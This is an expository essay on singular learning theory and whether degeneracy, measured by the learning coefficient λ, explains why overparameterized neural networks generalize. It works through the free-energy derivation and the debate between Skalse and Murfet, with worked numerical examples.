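# Does singular learning theory explain why overparameterized neural networks generalize?

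## The puzzle of generalization and the idea of effective complexity

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as updating probabilities in light of data. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it with his students and collaborators since about 2001. It deals with statistical models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. Most classical theorems exclude such models by assumption. Since about 2020, a group around Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei at the University of Melbourne has argued that Watanabe's theorems bear on the old puzzle of why networks with far more parameters than they seem to need still predict well on new data.

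A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers in small steps, usually by some form of gradient descent, to reduce the loss (a measure of error on a fixed set of training examples). A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, often more than there are training examples. It generalizes when it also predicts well on new examples from the same source.

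### Why counting parameters gives the wrong answer

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, illustrates the puzzle by comparing a polynomial with a neural network. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points has about 450,000 degrees of freedom left over, so it can do almost anything between the points, and we should expect it to predict poorly there. But a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, generalizes well, and adding parameters usually makes it better. A commenter objected that many polynomial regressions also improve again as one keeps adding higher degrees, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Skalse adds that the puzzle exists only while data are scarce relative to what the network can express, because classical theory already guarantees that any sufficiently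 well-behaved learner generalizes with unlimited data.

*NN Generalization*, an MIT lecture (Isola, 2024), reproduces results from experiments by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. An Inception network, a design built for images, has 1,649,402 parameters. Trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting, it fits every training image and still labels 85.75% of the test images correctly. A plain fully connected network with 1,735,178 parameters also fits every training image, but labels only 52.39% of the test images correctly. Both networks have over thirty parameters per training image, yet do far better than the 10% expected from guessing. Their parameter counts are nearly equal and their training scores are identical, so neither number can account for the gap of more than thirty points between their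 test scores.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, puts the classical expectation into a formula. It scores a model by

BIC = n·Lₙ + (d/2)·log n,

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of parameters and log the natural logarithm. Lₙ is the average loss at the best-fitting parameters, with loss meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Lower scores are better. The first term rewards fit and the second charges half a log n for every parameter.

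If Skalse's network fits the data perfectly, the first term of its BIC is zero and the second is 250,000 times 10.8, or about 2.7 million. A model with no parameters, which gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth whatever the image, has a first term of 50,000 times log 10, or about 115,000, and no penalty. BIC therefore ranks blind guessing far above a network that recognizes the digits. The factor in front of log n would have to fall from 250,000 to about 10,600 for the two to score equally.

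This is a little unfair to BIC, which is a large-sample formula and is not guaranteed to work when parameters outnumber examples ten to one. But Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, find a more basic fault in the derivation of the penalty, which more data would not fix. Levine (2026) summarizes the derivation in *Math for AI Safety*. Near the best parameter setting, the loss is assumed to rise quadratically in every direction. After n examples, the settings that remain plausible fill a ball whose radius is of order 1/√n, and in d dimensions such a ball has a volume of order n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2)·log n. Every parameter adds to the penalty because the loss is assumed to rise in every direction, which is false for a neural network.

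### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of distributions p(y|x, w), which give the probability of output y given input x for each parameter setting w. The data come from a true distribution q(y|x), which is called realizable if some w reproduces it exactly. A Bayesian starts with a prior φ(w), which spreads probability over the parameter settings before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that each setting gives to the observed data. The product, rescaled so that it adds up to one, is the posterior. The Bayesian then predicts by averaging over all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than choosing a single setting.

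The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. For a parameter setting w it is

K(w) = the average, over data from the true distribution, of log [q(y|x) / p(y|x, w)],

which is zero if w reproduces the truth and positive otherwise. Generalization error means this same divergence, taken between the truth and the learner's prediction, unless the text names another measure such as test accuracy. When the model predicts a number f(x, w) with Gaussian noise of variance one, and the truth has the same form, K(w) is half the average squared difference between f(x, w) and the true function.

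*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) defines a model as regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. That matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, and it is positive definite when a small change in any direction alters the distribution. A model that fails either condition is singular.

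A single ReLU unit is enough to violate both conditions. A ReLU unit, one of the most common building blocks of networks, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit might compute 3·ReLU(2x + 1). Tripling the numbers inside the bracket and dividing the outer weight by three gives ReLU(6x + 3), which is the same function. Any positive factor works in place of three, so the setting (2, 1, 3) lies on a curve of settings with identical predictions. Murfet and colleagues prove that every hidden ReLU unit in a network has a direction in which its weights can change without affecting the network's predictions, so the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

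Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 512 units therefore has 512 factorial equivalent orderings. These copies generally sit at separate points in parameter space, so swapping breaks the one-to-one condition without creating a direction in which the parameters can move continuously while the function stays the same.

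Unused units create many directions in which a network's weights can change without changing its function. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values. If its incoming weights and bias are all zero, its outgoing weight can take any value. Where these two cases meet, either the incoming weights or the outgoing weight can move away from zero without changing the function, but not both at once. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan describes this situation to Murfet, who answers that "symmetry" is not a sufficient word for it and that "degeneracy" is better. Degeneracy in this sense includes every direction along which the loss stays constant or rises more slowly than quadratically.

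*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) lists widely used singular models besides neural networks, including reduced-rank regression (linear regression through a bottleneck), Boltzmann machines and mixtures of normal distributions.

### The learning coefficient

If raw dimension is a misleading measure of complexity, we need another, and Watanabe's is based on volume. Let V(t) be the volume of the set of parameter settings w with K(w) below t, that is, the settings that are right to within a tolerance t. His measure depends on how quickly V(t) shrinks as t goes to zero.

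For one parameter with K(w) = w², the set is an interval of length 2√t, so its volume shrinks like t^(1/2). For d parameters and a sum of d squares, it is a ball of radius √t, and its volume shrinks like t^(d/2). In the interview with Filan, Murfet considers a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of eight squares. Two parameters don't affect the loss, so the exponent is 8/2 = 4, where a regular model would have 5. In cases like this, twice the exponent is the number of parameters that affect the loss.

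In real networks K(w) has crossings and flat stretches that no sum of squares describes. Watanabe proved that the volume nonetheless follows a single law under fairly general conditions. As t goes to zero,

V(t) ≈ c·t^λ·(−log t)^(m−1),

with c a positive constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m, which is at least one, is the multiplicity. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1. A singular model with a realizable truth has a λ of at most d/2, often much less. Algebraic geometers knew the quantity already, under the name of real log canonical threshold.

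*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. If λ = 3, halving the error tolerance leaves one eighth of the volume, and picking out one eighth of a region takes three bits.

A model with two parameters can illustrate the whole apparatus. The model predicts y = abx plus Gaussian noise, with a and b each between −1 and 1, and the true function is zero. K is then a constant times a²b², and the inputs can be scaled so that the constant is 1. K is zero on the two axes, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin.

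V(t) is the area where |ab| is below √t. Write s for √t and look first at the quarter where a and b are positive. For a below s, every b up to 1 qualifies, which contributes an area of s. For a above s, b has to stay below s/a, and integrating s/a from s to 1 contributes s·log(1/s). The four quarters together give

V(t) = 4s·(1 + log(1/s)) = 4√t·(1 + ½ log(1/t)).

For small t the logarithm dominates the 1, so the area is approximately 2·√t·log(1/t). Matching this to the general law gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas counting parameters would have given λ = d/2 = 1. The next table compares this area with that of a regular model with K = a² + b², for which V(t) is the area of a disc, πt.

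| Tolerance t | Area for K = a²b² | Area for K = a² + b² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.32 | 0.031 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.22 | 0.00031 | 714 |
| 0.000001 | 0.032 | 0.0000031 | about 10,000 |

The total area of the square is 4. At a tolerance of 0.01, about a third of the singular model's settings are good enough, compared with less than one in a hundred of the regular model's, and the ratio between these fractions grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks. The core idea of effective complexity is that a degenerate model has many near-optimal settings, so it takes less information to specify one.

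The same example shows that λ can be inaccurate at nonzero tolerances. Halving the tolerance should add λ = 0.5 bits, but it adds only 0.36 bits starting from t = 0.01 and 0.44 bits starting from one in a million. The exponent describes the limit as t goes to zero, and because of the logarithm even this tiny model approaches that limit slowly.

The values of λ and m can also depend on the point where they are computed. Near a = ½, b = 0, well away from the crossing, K looks like b²/4, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so the crossing in this model adds only the logarithm. Other shapes lower the exponent. Lau and colleagues draw the case K = a²b⁴, where the fourth power makes the loss rise more slowly than any quadratic bowl and λ drops to 1/4. Computing the exponent in a small neighbourhood of one particular solution gives the local learning coefficient, which researchers estimate for trained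 networks. Lau and colleagues also prove that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, whereas rescaling ReLU weights is enough to change measures of flatness based on the curvature of the loss.

Rescaling symmetry barely lowers λ in a network of realistic size. The smallest network in Isola's table has one layer of 512 hidden units and 1,209,866 parameters, so a regular model of that size would have a λ of 604,933. Rescaling frees one direction per ReLU unit, 512 in all, which lowers λ to 604,677. This 0.04% reduction is too small to help solve the puzzle. Similarly, Murfet told Filan that degeneracy would be a boring technicality if it came only from such generic symmetries.

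Now suppose that the true function needs only 100 of the 512 units. Each of the other 412 can have its ten outgoing weights set to zero, which lets its 2,353 incoming parameters take any values. That leaves 969,436 parameters free to vary, so λ is at most about 120,000. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the true function being simpler than the network. In a regular model λ is d/2 whatever the data, while in a singular model it depends on the true function. The 100-unit figure is an assumption, and the calculation doesn't show whether a network that small is a useful model for real photographs, such as those of cats and lorries.

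The BIC penalty, (d/2)·log n, is the negative logarithm of a volume at a tolerance of about 1/n. Setting t = 1/n in Watanabe's volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives a leading term of λ·log n. This term replaces (d/2)·log n in his formula for the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian model assigns to the training data.

### Two questions about generalization

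Whether this explains generalization depends on which question is being asked. In a comment under Skalse's post, Murfet separates two questions that people conflate as the generalization puzzle. Question (i) is how an overparameterized model can generalize at all, when BIC and similar versions of Occam's razor imply that it should not. Question (ii) is why neural networks, out of all possible overparameterized models, do generalize on the data people actually train them on.

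A possibility proof is enough for (i). It has to exhibit a mechanism that keeps generalization error from depending on the raw parameter count, and that works at the sample sizes and for the kind of learner that people use. It need not show that networks always benefit. Murfet thinks the theory comes close but lists three open questions: whether the limit of unlimited data is appropriate in practice, how the error of a Bayesian average relates to the test error of a network trained by gradient descent, and whether technical hypotheses such as relatively finite variance (a bound on how much the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and another can fluctuate, given its mean) hold in realistic settings. Levine similarly thinks the theory gives a precise answer for Bayesian prediction but leaves the question open for gradient descent. Skalse grants (i) but finds it less impressive.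 He argues that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some prior probability to every computable model, and that overparameterization would not worry such a reasoner.

Answering question (ii) requires much more. The answer must rest on a fact about neural networks that isn't true of overparameterized models in general, because an argument that applies equally well to the degree-500,000 polynomial cannot explain why the network performs better. It must also take the data into account, since the same networks can memorize random labels, from which there is nothing to generalize. A fair test is whether the answer explains the CIFAR-10 figures, where two networks of similar size both fit the training set perfectly, but one classifies 86% of the test images correctly and the other 52%.

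On this question, Skalse and Murfet agreed about the mathematics. Expository posts with titles like *Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor* had left some readers thinking that the theory settles (ii). Murfet wrote that he had met such people, and he accepted Skalse's complaint as fair. He said that the theory, in its current form, gives no deep reason why neural networks in particular do well on natural datasets. He added that nobody understands what distinguishes neural networks from generic singular models, or what "natural" means.

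He does claim that the theory narrows (ii). For large n, a Bayesian counterpart of test error depends on the loss, λ and a second constant ν, the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the log-likelihood varies across the posterior. That leaves the question of why networks on natural data have low values of all three. Skalse calls this reduction relevant and non-trivial, but thinks the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes, gives a much shorter route to an answer.

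## The case that degeneracy explains generalization

Supporters of the theory rely on two results about a Bayesian learner. After n examples, its expected generalization error is about λ/n, whatever the parameter count. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, its posterior concentrates on those with the smallest λ. If both results carry over to real networks, a large network can predict well because its good solutions are degenerate, without an added penalty for size. Both results follow from the volume law, and the derivation is short except for one step.

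### From volume to free energy

Write Lₙ(w) for the average loss of the setting w on the n training examples. The probability that w gives to the whole dataset is then exp(−n·Lₙ(w)). A Bayesian who has not yet settled on any w averages this over the prior:

Zₙ = ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

This is the marginal likelihood, and the free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ.

Suppose that the truth is realizable. The loss then splits into two parts, Lₙ(w) = Sₙ + Kₙ(w). Sₙ is the loss that the true distribution itself would suffer on these examples. Kₙ(w) is the average over the examples of log [q(y|x) / p(y|x, w)], so it is the sample version of the divergence K(w) and approaches it as n grows. Since Sₙ does not depend on w, it comes out of the integral. Replacing Kₙ by K gives

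Zₙ ≈ exp(−n·Sₙ) · ∫ exp(−n·K(w)) φ(w) dw.

That replacement is the hard step. Nearly all of the integral's value comes from settings where K(w) is of order 1/n, and random noise in the sample could outweigh differences that small. The condition of relatively finite variance prevents this. Levine states it as a requirement that the second moment of the log-likelihood ratio be at most a constant C times K(w). At a setting with K(w) = s/n, the sum n·Kₙ(w) therefore has mean s and variance at most C·s, and neither grows with n. The noise shifts the free energy by a random amount that stays bounded as n grows. Proving this for all settings at once, including crossings, requires Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem that provides new coordinates in which K looks locally like a product of powers.

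The remaining integral depends only on how much prior volume lies at each level of K. Let V(t) be the volume of the settings with K(w) below t, weighted by the prior. Slicing the integral by level, integrating by parts and measuring the tolerance in units of 1/n turns it into

∫ exp(−n·K(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) · V(s/n) ds.

So the marginal likelihood is, up to the factor exp(−n·Sₙ), an average of the volume at tolerances around 1/n. Now insert the volume law, V(t) ≈ c·t^λ·(−log t)^(m−1). For large n, log s is negligible beside log n, so V(s/n) is approximately c·s^λ·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). The factors containing n move outside the integral, which leaves a constant times n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

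Fₙ = n·Sₙ + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + a bounded random term.

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so this reduces to the BIC, up to the bounded term. In a singular model, the coefficient of log n depends on the geometry of the solutions.

The two-parameter models from the previous section show the size of the difference. With a uniform prior on the square and n = 10,000, the integral for K = a² + b² is about 0.000079, so the penalty added to n·Sₙ is 9.5 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). For K = a²b², the integral is about 0.050 and the penalty is 3.0 nats. Both models have two parameters and contain the true distribution, but the singular one gives the data a probability about 630 times higher.

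### From free energy to generalization error

The ratio Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ is the probability that the Bayesian, having seen n examples, gives to the next one. The increase in free energy, Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ, is therefore the loss on a fresh example. On average that loss is the entropy S of the true distribution, which no learner can avoid, plus the divergence between the truth and the Bayesian's prediction. This divergence is the generalization error Gₙ, so

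E[Gₙ] = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ] − S.

In the formula for the free energy, the first term grows by S on average, which cancels. The second grows by λ·(log(n+1) − log n), which is close to λ/n. The log log term contributes only about (m−1)/(n·log n), which is smaller. Hence

E[Gₙ] ≈ λ/n.

Subtracting two approximations does not rigorously prove the result, because the bounded remainder could change by more than 1/n from one example to the next. Levine states the result as a separate theorem, with an error that vanishes faster than 1/n.

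In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Hoogland (2025) presents this as the solution to the classical dilemma. In the classical Bayesian formula, excess error is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of samples, so a billion-parameter network should not generalize. The 512-unit network of the previous section shows the same problem at a smaller scale. Treated as a regular model, it has λ = d/2 = 604,933, so with 50,000 training images the predicted excess error λ/n is 12 nats per image, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. A large-sample formula is not credible at such values, but it clearly overestimates the error.

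By the same arithmetic, an error of 0.1 nats per image would require a λ of about 5,000, less than one hundredth of d/2. If 100 of the 512 units suffice, as supposed earlier, the bound on λ/n falls only to 2.4, which is still no better than guessing. So supporters need far more degeneracy than a few hundred idle units provide.

### Why λ is at most d/2

Degeneracy can only help here, because λ can never exceed d/2. At any setting w₀ that reproduces the truth, K is zero. Since K cannot be negative, w₀ is a minimum and the slope of K there is zero. Near w₀, K therefore rises no faster than some constant times the squared distance from w₀. All settings within a distance of order √t then have K below t, and they fill a ball whose volume is of order t^(d/2). V(t) is at least as large as the volume of this ball. If λ were greater than d/2, the volume law would make V(t) smaller than that for small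 enough t, which is impossible.

Suppose next that K is zero along a surface of dimension k. The ball becomes a tube around the surface, with a volume of order t^((d−k)/2), and the bound drops to (d−k)/2. Each free direction therefore lowers the bound by 1/2. The count of free weights in the 512-unit network relies on this rule. The result is still only an upper bound on λ, since higher powers such as the b⁴ in a²b⁴ lower λ further.

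If a regular model and a singular model have the same number of parameters and can both express the true distribution, then for large n the singular model's expected Bayesian error is no higher than the regular model's, and usually lower. In this sense, the title of the 2020 paper by Murfet, Wei and colleagues, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, is fair.

### Why the posterior prefers degenerate solutions

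A small λ would be of little use if the learner settled on some other solution with a large one. The free energy formula also covers this, because it holds for each neighbourhood of parameter space separately, with the loss and the local learning coefficient of the solution found there. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write out the comparison between two solutions A and B. To leading order, the logarithm of the posterior odds in favour of A is

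n·(loss of B − loss of A) + (λ of B − λ of A)·log n.

Suppose A has λ = 10 and B has λ = 30. If they fit equally well, then after 1,000 examples the odds on A are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, to one, ignoring constant factors. If B's loss is instead lower by 0.01 per example, its better fit adds 0.01·n to the log odds on B, while A's greater degeneracy subtracts 20·log n. A is more probable until n is about 20,000. Beyond that B is more probable, and at 100,000 examples the log odds favor it by about 770 nats.

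Hoogland describes the same sequence in his talk. With little data, the posterior concentrates on the simpler, less accurate solution, and at a critical sample size it jumps to the more accurate and more complex one. He compares singular learning theory to thermodynamics, in that physicists had to replace energy with free energy, which also accounts for entropy, and the theory replaces loss with a quantity that also accounts for degeneracy.

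Levine combines the two results. Among solutions that reproduce the truth exactly, the most degenerate neighbourhoods take up a growing share of the posterior as n increases, and these neighbourhoods also generalize best according to λ/n. The learner thus has a built-in form of Occam's razor, with simplicity measured by λ. This is the strongest part of the supporters' case. In classical model selection, a statistician must compare several models and penalize each for its size, whereas here the comparison happens within one large model and follows from Bayes' rule alone.

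Levine adds that the theory doesn't guarantee that the favoured solution implements the intended behaviour, which matters for safety. A shortcut that matches the intended behaviour on the training distribution but fails elsewhere could have a lower λ than the intended solution.

### Bits of refinement and the size of a basin

Because λ is about volume, many expositions describe it as the breadth of the basin around a solution. *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* gives the intuition that broader basins take up more volume, so they need fewer bits to locate and count as simpler. *learning coefficient estimation the details* equates λ with "basin broadness" but defines broadness as the exponent in the volume law, which is not what most people would picture.

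Murfet thinks the picture is misleading. In his exchange with Skalse under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he describes the local learning coefficient as the entropy needed, per sample, to refine an almost true parameter. Suppose the learner has a setting with K(w) below 1/n. Doubling the data halves this tolerance, and meeting the new tolerance takes the λ extra bits described in the previous section. Adding a single example lowers the tolerance from 1/n to 1/(n+1), which takes λ/n nats. This equals the generalization error, so on this reading the error is the information needed for the next small correction to the parameter.

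The overall size of a basin affects the constant c in the volume law, not λ. This constant adds −log c to the free energy, an amount that does not grow with n. Murfet says he would agree that the result was underwhelming if λ only reflected which solutions occupy a large region under the prior.

A basin with a larger λ can be much bigger than one with a smaller λ, as two one-parameter examples show. The first, K = w²/10,000, is a very wide parabola with λ = 1/2. The second, K = w⁴, has λ = 1/4. The parameter values with K below t span a length of 200·√t in the first basin and 2·t^(1/4) in the second. At t = 0.01 these lengths are 20 and 0.63, so the first basin is about thirty times larger. The two are equal at t = 10⁻⁸, and below that the second is larger, by a factor of ten at t = 10⁻¹². A Bayesian with equal prior density on both would therefore prefer the wide parabola until it had seen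 roughly a hundred million examples.

Murfet is right about what λ is, but the example also shows that at ordinary sample sizes the constant he sets aside can outweigh the term he cares about. Hoogland seems aware of the ambiguity too. In his talk, he introduces λ as a measure of how broad a basin is, then warns that "broader" can be misleading.

Some evidence supports the information reading in practice. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that allows the shortest encoding of the data, to singular models. It then compares estimates of the local learning coefficient with the compressibility of the Pythia language models. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress. With quantization, which stores each weight at lower numerical precision, the relation between the estimate and the compressibility in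 bits was linear over a large part of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so this is a useful independent check on whether the estimates measure complexity. It does not show whether low complexity is what makes these models generalize.

### How much the supporters claim

The boldest statement of the case is the title of Hoogland's blog post, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. Skalse singled out the post's chain of equivalences for criticism: complex singularities mean fewer parameters, which mean simpler functions, which mean better generalization. If "parameters" means effective parameters, the first link is close to the definition of λ. The λ/n formula also leads directly from a low λ to a low Bayesian error. The link through "simpler functions" has no counterpart in the derivation above. Murfet called the title clickbait but defended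 the body of the post, where Hoogland calls the theory a promising route to understanding generalization and lists many obstacles.

Liam Carroll's *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* has a title nearly as strong, but its text is more careful. Its main claim is that we can now understand why singular models have the capacity to generalize well. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an earlier post in the series, centrally claims that λ, also called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), is the correct measure of a model's effective dimensionality.

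Carroll considered writing "can obey" in the title but decided that it would obscure the point. He argued that ordinary linear regression can also obey Occam's razor if one sets the high-order coefficients to zero, but that its posterior does not concentrate on such points. The free energy formula supports a slightly different version of this argument. If the true high-order coefficients of a regular model are zero, its posterior will concentrate near those values given enough data, but its complexity penalty is (d/2)·log n however simple the truth is, whereas a singular model's penalty is smaller for some truths than for others. Skalse objected even to "can". He replied that if a Bayesian learner obeys some form of Occam's razor, the reason must lie in its prior and its parameter-function map, and that the theory explains little about either.

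Lau and colleagues make a claim of similar strength in the 2025 version of their paper, where they call the local learning coefficient a crucial tool for reconciling the apparent contradiction between the complexity of deep learning and the principle of parsimony. Calling it a tool allows that the reconciliation may be unfinished.

In his 2025 talk, Hoogland still answers the generalization question in one sentence, "the answer from SLT is degeneracy", but with two qualifications. First, the theory models training by gradient descent as an idealized Bayesian process. He concedes that this leaves a gap and proposes testing the theory's predictions on real networks. Second, he treats degeneracy as a first answer that itself needs explaining, much as entropy did before statistical physics. He thinks the deeper answer is algorithmic structure, meaning that networks can learn general algorithms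 with many layers of internal organization, not just lookup tables. This goes well beyond Watanabe's theorems and bears more directly on why neural networks in particular do well.

Work from 2026 is more cautious about theory and more ambitious in its experiments. Wang and Murfet use the preference for low λ to steer training. They study small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly, one that checks whether the brackets nest properly and one that only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the λ of each solution, changed the data to raise the λ of the algorithm they did not want, and retrained. The share of networks that learned each algorithm shifted. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed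 the data based on a prediction. They still describe the match between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior as a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and the task is synthetic.

Murfet's own position is the most modest. He thinks the theory comes close to answering question (i) but is far from answering (ii). The only results specific to neural networks that he could list for Skalse were older results on λ for networks with tanh units, more recent bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Miki Aoyagi's then forthcoming work on deep linear networks, where λ stays bounded no matter how many layers the network has. He thought the theory was more valuable for understanding phase transitions and how structure emerges during training than for explaining generalization, though that work might "end up circling back to say something about generalisation, eventually".

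## The objection that low λ need not mean a simple function

No theorem supports the step from fewer effective parameters to simpler functions in Hoogland's chain of equivalences, and Joar Skalse's 2023 criticism targets this step. Without disputing Watanabe's mathematics, he argues that a low λ shows that a solution is easy for one particular model to represent, which need not make it simple, or likely to be true, by any standard outside that model.

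### The argument

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse reasons from three premises:

1. To understand how a learner generalizes, we have to understand its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well.
2. The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner comes from its prior over the parameters and from its parameter-function map.
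3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both.

He concludes that the theory cannot, at its core, explain generalization.

The first premise applies when data are scarce, since enough examples would outweigh any bias. The second premise is exactly true of a Bayesian learner. Each setting of the weights computes a function, so a prior over weights gives a prior over functions, and the weights affect predictions only through the functions they compute. Two learners with the same prior over functions therefore make the same predictions from the same data, even if they represent those functions with different weights.

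Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Skalse defends it by arguing that the theorems need only weak conditions on the prior and hold for any sufficiently smooth map, so they apply equally to learners that generalize badly. He calls the λ/n result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". In his view, it guarantees good generalization relative to the learner's own prior, which is of little use unless we separately believe that this prior suits the real problems we expect to face.

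The λ/n formula holds for each fixed truth that the model can express, including truths to which the prior gives little weight. Skalse's worry still applies in a slightly different form, because λ varies from one truth to another and a low λ helps a learner only for truths that occur. The theorem gives the rate at which a learner approaches each truth, but we still need to know whether the truths with low λ are the ones we meet.

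### The polynomial example

To show that λ and simplicity can come apart, Skalse built a polynomial of degree four whose coefficients are products of different numbers of parameters. In the version he first published, the model was

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

In Skalse's example, the only training point is (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considers the constant function the most sensible guess, but he argues that λ is lowest at x⁴ because more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged there.

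A commenter objected that the count gives the opposite result. At the constant solution with θ₁ = 1 and the other fourteen parameters at zero, any one of those fourteen can vary without changing the function. Skalse agreed that he had put the parameters "the wrong way around" and reversed the model. In the current version, the coefficient of x⁴ is the single parameter θ₁, and the constant term is a product of five parameters.

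Counting directions is the wrong test for either version. In Skalse's summary of the theory, a point where two valleys of constant loss cross has two fewer effective dimensions. That count would leave no effective dimensions at the crossing in the earlier example K = a²b², but λ there is still 1/2 and only the multiplicity m is higher.

Murfet said he wasn't sure which solution had the lower λ, and neither Skalse nor the commenter gave values. The values below are instead derived from two standard rules. When K is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the λ's of the terms add up, and so do the values of m − 1. When K = (w₁⋯wₖ)², λ = 1/2 and m = k, whereas when K = (w₁⋯wₖ − 1)², λ is still 1/2 but m = 1.

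Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the inputs take at least five different values. K is zero only when all five coefficients are correct, and it stays within constant factors of the sum of their squared errors. So each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whatever the true function is.

| True function | λ | m, original model | m, reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 11 | 7 |
| x | 5/2 | 10 | 8 |
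| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 8 | 10 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 7 | 11 |

A larger m lowers the free energy by a multiple of log log n, so the original model slightly favours the constant and the reversed one slightly favours x⁴. This preference is unreliable at ordinary sample sizes. With n = 1,000 and m = 11, λ·log n is 17.3 and (m−1)·log log n is 19.3, so the formula gives a penalty of −2. The true penalty cannot be negative, because it is minus the logarithm of an average of numbers that never exceed one. The bounded term that the formula leaves unspecified must matter substantially here.

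With Skalse's single data point, λ doesn't distinguish the solutions. At x = 1 every power of x equals one, so K = ½(S − 1)², where S is the sum of the five products. Changing θ₁ changes S at a constant rate, whatever the other parameters are. The solutions therefore form a smooth fourteen-dimensional surface, and K rises quadratically in the one remaining direction, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every solution in both versions of the model.

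Even so, a Bayesian with the reversed model would probably prefer x⁴. If the prior draws each parameter uniformly between −2 and 2, we can measure this preference by comparing the chance that all the coefficients land within 0.1 of those of x⁴ with the same chance for the constant. The three middle coefficients don't affect the comparison, and neither does θ₁, which is as likely to be near one as near zero. The product of five parameters falls within 0.1 of zero about 32% of the time, but within 0.1 of one only 1.9% of the time. This makes x⁴ about 17 times as probable as the constant, and the data point barely changes the odds because both functions fit it. A wider prior weakens this preference but doesn't reverse it.

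So Skalse seems to be right about what this learner would prefer but wrong that λ is the reason. The preference comes from the prior and the parameter-function map, as we would expect from his second premise.

The corrected values also help to separate Murfet's two questions. A regular model with fifteen parameters would have λ = 7.5. This one has λ = 2.5, the same as an ordinary polynomial with five coefficients, so to leading order the ten redundant parameters do not worsen generalization. That is an answer to question (i), how an overparameterized model can generalize at all. But λ is the same for every polynomial of degree four or less, so it gives the learner no preference for simpler ones, even though it is far below d/2.

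### A model where λ does favour the more complex function

A one-parameter model makes the point that Skalse wanted to make:

f(x) = (1 − u³)x².

If the true function is x², the solution is u = 0. The error at u is −u³x², so K grows as u⁶ and λ = 1/6. If the true function is zero, the solution is u = 1. Near that point 1 − u³ is approximately linear, so K is approximately quadratic and λ = 1/2. Most people would call zero the simpler function, but its λ is three times as high. Its expected error for large n is also three times as high, at 1/(2n) compared with 1/(6n).

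Other parameterizations of the same functions give other answers.

| Model | λ if the truth is x² | λ if the truth is zero |
|---|---|---|
| c·x² | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1 − u³)·x² | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| v³·x² | 1/2 | 1/6 |

All three models can express every multiple of x² and nothing else. The cubes change only how much of parameter space lies near each function. If u is uniform between −2 and 2, the prior probability that the coefficient is within 0.01 of one is about 11%, compared with only 0.17% for within 0.01 of zero.

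The degeneracy disappears if we treat c = 1 − u³ as the parameter. The uniform prior on u becomes a prior on c proportional to |1 − c|^(−2/3), which goes to infinity at c = 1. The predictions and λ stay the same. We can describe this learner as having either a degenerate loss at x² or a prior that strongly favours x², and no data could distinguish the two descriptions.

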